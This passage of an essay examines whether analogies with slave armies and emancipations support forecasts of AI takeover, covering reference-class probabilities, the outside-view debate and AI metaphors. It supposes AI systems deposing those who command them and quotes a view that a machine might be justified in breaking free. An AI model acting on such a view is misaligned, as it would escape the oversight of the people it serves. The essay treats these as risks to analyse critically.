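This version does better because each cause has a plausible counterpart, and the differences in the last column all make a takeover less likely without ruling it out. The last difference matters most, and it could disappear if people handed over more of the work. But the conclusion has to stay close to the source case. Egypt supports the claim that powerful subordinates can remove those who command them, but hardly supports the claim that they would exterminate everyone.

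Comparing the two arguments is slightly unfair, because the second claims much less. One case is enough to show that something can happen, but even many peaceful cases can't show that it never will. The first argument would be much easier to defend if it concluded only that feared subordinates may turn out to be harmless. Textbooks say that an analogy is more plausible when its conclusion is weaker.

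The philosopher John Norton argues that facts about the particular subject justify an analogy, and that no formal rule can replace them. Bartha (2020) agrees that there is no universal scheme for reasoning by analogy. In Aristotle's account, someone arguing from an example moves from a known case to a general rule, and then from the rule to a new case. This suggests that one Mamluk regiment in Egypt can't establish the rule that any capable agent resists removal. If people already knew the rule, they could apply it to AI without the Mamluks. History is most useful when people suspect a general cause and want to know what to test for.

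### Turning history into a probability

Forecasters often start from a reference class, a set of past events of the same kind as the one they want to predict. If 3 of the last 100 bridges of some type collapsed, 3% is a reasonable first estimate for the next one. Zach Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), tried to do this for artificial general intelligence (AGI) far more capable than people. His estimates of the chance that it would cause human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. He called the exercise rough and meant the figures as priors, starting points to be adjusted in light of other arguments. They also predate today's AI agents, so his method is now more interesting than the forecast itself.

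Freitas-Groff used six reference classes and calculated a probability of extinction within fifty years for five of them. The table shows his weighted averages.

| Reference class | What he counted | Average estimate for extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Species much more capable than earlier ones | Other species that died out | 6.7% |
| Earlier inventions that might have seemed threatening | Extinctions they caused (none) | 3.9% |
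| Consumer products | Serious defects in cars, medicines and meat | 2.3% |
| AI systems up to 2023 | Harmful incidents, extrapolated to eight billion deaths | 0.07% |
| Other alleged threats to human survival | The estimated danger from asteroids, supernovae, biological weapons and so on | 0.005% |
| Governments and corporations | The share of resources they control | None |

The highest average is more than a thousand times the lowest. Freitas-Groff gave most weight to the first class. He found the record of AI incidents uninformative about extinction because there had been so few deaths to extrapolate from. He also estimated that AGI would control between 5% and 60% of the resources now available to humans.

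None of the six classes consists of slaves, servants, soldiers or any other subordinates. Freitas-Groff considered counting the disappearance of indigenous peoples under governments and corporations, but left it out because the figures mostly measured absorption into a larger society. His exercise therefore provides no direct evidence on whether the history of masters and subordinates should make people more or less worried about AI.

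The answer also depends on choices made within a class, such as which species to count alongside humans. About half of all species of very large animals died out after humans reached them. Counting only humans gives an extinction rate of 50%. There are eight species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knew of no other that had caused extinctions, so the average great ape species accounts for about 6%. Averaging the same extinctions over the roughly 450 species of primate gives about 0.1%.

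For inventions, he used a standard statistical rule. If n is the number of past cases and h is the number in which the event happened, then

estimated chance = (0.5 + h) / (1 + n)

Statisticians call the starting assumption a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior. It works like adding half a case in which the event happened and half a case in which it did not. With no real cases, the rule gives 50%, and each real case pulls the estimate towards the observed rate. No invention has caused human extinction, so h is zero. Counting nine broad categories of threatening invention gives 0.5/10, or 5%, while counting about 80 separate inventions gives roughly 0.6%. Freitas-Groff expected his figures from this rule to be too high, because the rule starts from even odds and leaves out everything else we know, such as how long humanity has survived.

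### The same rule applied to subordinates

The example below applies this rule to the history of subordinates. The numbers of cases and their outcomes are invented to show how the arithmetic works.

| Reference class and outcome | Invented cases (n) | Invented hits (h) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emancipations followed by a massacre of former masters | 20 | 1 | 1.5/21 = 7% |
| The same, leaving out the one that ended in a massacre | 19 | 0 | 0.5/20 = 2.5% |
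| Slave armies that took the throne | 10 | 4 | 4.5/11 = 41% |
| Slave armies that killed or deposed any ruler | 10 | 8 | 8.5/11 = 77% |
| Slave armies that exterminated the population | 10 | 0 | 0.5/11 = 4.5% |
| Emancipations followed by a massacre and slave armies that took the throne, counted together | 30 | 5 | 5.5/31 = 18% |

Someone who thinks of advanced AI as a freed slave would start from about 7%, and someone who thinks of it as a slave-soldier from about 41%. They could agree on every historical fact and still differ by a factor of nearly six. The formula can't settle which of them is right, because they disagree about what AI resembles. Combining the two classes gives 18%, but this hides the disagreement without resolving it, since the figure depends on how many examples of each kind someone happened to collect.

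The second row of the table shows that removing one disputable case cuts the estimate by almost two-thirds. Someone could reasonably leave Haiti out of a list of emancipations because the massacre followed France's attempt to restore slavery, or keep it in because the killers were former slaves.

The estimate depends just as much on which outcome one fears. The same ten invented armies give 77%, 41% or 4.5%. The 4.5% is for extermination, which never happened in the invented history, so it is above zero only because of the prior. With 100 armies and still no extermination, it would fall to 0.5%. A person who starts with coups and ends with human extinction has changed the outcome partway through the argument.

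The unit of counting affects the result too. Suppose the ten armies lasted 150 years each on average. With four seizures of the throne in 1,500 years of service, the rule gives a chance of 0.3% a year, or about 14% over fifty years, whereas the figure of 41% covers an army's whole existence. Real cases are also not independent of one another. Britain's abolition of slavery in 1834, for example, could count as one emancipation, since it was one act of parliament, or as a separate one for each colony.

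### The quarrel over the "outside view"

In psychology, taking the outside view means predicting from how similar cases turned out, and taking the inside view means reasoning from the details of the present case. The outside view has a good record. Freitas-Groff quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the management scholar Dan Lovallo, who wrote that the outside view is much more likely than the inside view to give a realistic estimate when people apply both equally well. He also cites research finding that the best forecasters typically start with a base rate and then adjust it.

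Yudkowsky objects to applying this finding to AI in the LessWrong post *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*. In one of the studies supporting the finding, Japanese students expected to finish an essay ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. When researchers asked when they had finished similar work in the past, they said one day before the deadline. They would have predicted better by relying on that answer instead of their plans. Yudkowsky accepts this for essays, because each new essay is similar to many earlier ones, but he denies that self-improving AI belongs to any such group of similar cases.

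Yudkowsky's second complaint was that people can choose whichever reference class suits them, which he called "reference class tennis". One LessWrong writer had put belief in a coming AI revolution in the class of beliefs in a coming new world, which had supposedly never come true. Hanson had put AI in a class with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, and predicted an economy that would double every week or two. Yudkowsky said that if he had to pick a class, it would contain the origin of life and the start of human design, and he would conclude that people who expect things to go on much as before will look foolish. He preferred to reason about causes and accept that his predictions would be weak and vague.

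Hanson replied in the comments that he had spent a lot of time on Yudkowsky's arguments and was not trying to end the discussion. He saw the two methods as lying on a continuum. The outside view uses categories close to the surface, whose value is widely known, while the inside view uses more theoretical categories and longer chains of inference. He wanted people to compare the track records of their categories, including Yudkowsky's favourites, "intelligence" and "self-improving". Yudkowsky answered that in cases like this people search for a reference class that supports what they already believe, and that calling it the "outside view" then hides how they chose it.

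Freitas-Groff responded to both complaints in 2023. He agreed that a reference class should start a discussion, not end it. But he thought some classes are more plausible than others, and that the spread of results is informative because it shows which comparison a person has to rely on to get a high or low estimate. In his results, the more someone relies on what humans did to other animals, the more worried they should be.

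Yudkowsky's barrel is a good test of the history of subordinates. A planter in 1834 who wanted to know what emancipation would bring could have learned something from earlier emancipations, which involved the same kinds of people and similar crops and laws. AI differs from those cases more than they differ from one another, because both sides in every case were human. A percentage drawn from them therefore deserves very little weight in a forecast about AI. Hanson's warning still applies to reasoning about causes instead, because a long chain of reasoning about what goals an AI would have can go wrong at any step. But researchers can now test some of those steps on real systems, which they could not do when Yudkowsky and Hanson had this argument.

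### Which cases people get to see

A reference class can mislead when the cases people see or choose are not typical of all the cases. This distortion is called a selection effect. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 rulers kept slave armies and 10 lost power to them. If chroniclers described all 10 coups but only 9 of the 90 uneventful cases, a historian would find that more than half of the known armies had seized power, although the true share was a tenth.

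The person making the argument then selects again. Miller's catalogue consists of cases that went badly, and someone who wanted to dismiss the fear could compile an equally long list of panics that came to nothing. Both lists might be entirely accurate. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that the presentation of an analogy is "always partisan", because its advocates stress the likenesses and its critics stress the differences. Mill's method also fails because it treats the known resemblances as a random sample, when someone chose them for a purpose.

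Selection bias is most severe for extinction. Nobody could look back on a case in which humanity died out, so the historical record would show no human extinction whether the danger had been small or large. Freitas-Groff mentions this as a weakness of comparing AI with natural threats. It is less of a problem for revolts and coups, because somebody usually survives to write about them.

To correct the sample, a historian would have to choose the cases before knowing how they ended. They could, for example, list every ruler in a region who kept slave-soldiers for at least ten years, and only then find out what happened to each. This would be slow, and it wouldn't settle whether AI belongs in the class, but it would replace the invented counts above with real ones.

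### Why comparisons persuade people anyway

These comparisons provide limited evidence, but they may still influence people's judgment. The psychologist Thomas Gilovich found signs of this in *Seeing the past in the present* (1981). He asked 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches to rate imaginary players. They gave higher ratings when a description included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional who played in the same position.

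Gilovich then asked 42 political science students what should be done about an imaginary international crisis. Different versions included details that were irrelevant to the decision but recalled either the Second World War or Vietnam. In one version, for example, refugees fled in railway boxcars, and in the other they fled in small boats. Students who read the version that recalled the Second World War favoured stronger intervention. The samples were small, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But someone who hears AI systems described as "chained" or "escaping" may likewise be influenced by a remembered history before anyone has argued that it applies.

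Real governments also reason this way. In *Analogies at War*, Yuen Foong Khong (1992) asked whether American leaders use historical analogies to make decisions or only to justify them afterwards. He interviewed senior officials, studied declassified documents about the Vietnam War, and concluded that three comparisons could account for the choices the United States made. Comparisons with the Korean War and the concessions to Hitler at Munich in 1938 encouraged officials to fight, while the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam in 1954 was a warning against it. Officials who write memos are also trying to persuade one another, so it is hard to be sure which comparisons moved them. Still, Khong makes a good case that analogies help leaders work out what sort of situation they face, and he uses psychology to explain why they often do it badly.

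The same thing could easily happen with AI policy. An official thinking of the Mamluks will ask which systems control weapons, while one thinking of the Christmas scare will ask who is spreading rumours. Both questions are useful, but each official may never ask the other's.

Evidence that a single word can change people's minds is much weaker. In a 2011 experiment, Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave people a report about crime in a city. Those who read that crime was a "beast" were more likely to recommend tougher law enforcement than those who read that it was a "virus", though most of the second group also preferred enforcement. In 2014, Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers published four follow-up experiments that included a version with no metaphor. Reading the report increased support for enforcement whichever version people saw, and the metaphor had no effect. Thibodeau and Boroditsky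 replied the next year with new experiments in which the effect returned. Any such effect is probably small and dependent on the details. Calling an AI system a "slave" or a "servant" once may therefore do little to change people's minds, although a full story with characters and an ending might do more.

Comparisons with slavery also exert a moral pressure that most comparisons lack. Few people want to sound like Gaius Cassius, who told the Roman senate that masters could control slaves only by terror. A listener may therefore drop a worry about AI out of shame at seeming to share his view, without having learned anything about AI. Stories of murdered sultans instead evoke the dread of betrayal by someone trusted.

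### Fifty-five ways to describe AI

People who find one comparison compelling often forget how many others are available. In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, Matthijs Maas lists 55 analogies for AI and what each tends to suggest to policymakers. The analogies include a brain, an alien, an animal, a weapon, a judge, a pollutant and the new electricity. Comparing AI to a product suggests product safety rules, while comparing it to an agent raises the problem of getting it to serve its principal.

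The list also includes "slave", which Maas says suggests that people should fully own and control AI and give it no standing. This is close to what Bryson means by the word. Dihal takes the opposite meaning, using the history of slavery to ask whether an intelligent machine might be justified in breaking free. The word can therefore support opposite policies, depending on whether the speaker is thinking of what slaveholders claimed or what they did. Maas lists Hanson's description of AI as humanity's "mind children" separately and links it to the duties of parents.

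Lawyers have already met this problem with autonomous weapons. Some compare these systems to ordinary weapons, and others to combatants, child soldiers or animals used in war, and each comparison has different consequences under the laws of war. Maas also gives an example of a comparison that fails Bartha's second condition. Publishing a software flaw has traditionally helped defenders because they can repair it, and some people infer that AI researchers should publish openly too. That benefit may not carry over, because nobody can issue a repair for human gullibility if an AI system exploits it.

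Maas warns that an analogy can hide alternatives, miss an important feature of the technology or suggest one that it lacks. He does not recommend giving up analogies, and doubts that anyone could. He also says a metaphor can't in some sense be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. This is reasonable for a phrase that helps people picture something, but too generous to an argument that uses the past to predict the future, because the prediction can turn out to be false.

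### A checklist for any such comparison

1. Write down the mapping, and say whether "the master" means a company, a government or all of humanity.
2. Decide whether the conclusion is about why people are afraid, how dangerous AI is, or what people owe to it.
3. Find what caused the outcome in the source case, and check that AI has a counterpart.
4. Look for a known difference that would stop that cause from working.
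5. Ask how the speaker came to choose this case, and find a similar one that ended differently.
6. If there is a percentage, change the class, the outcome and the unit of counting, and see how far it moves.
7. Check whether anyone has tested the same point on actual AI systems, and if so, give that evidence more weight than the history.
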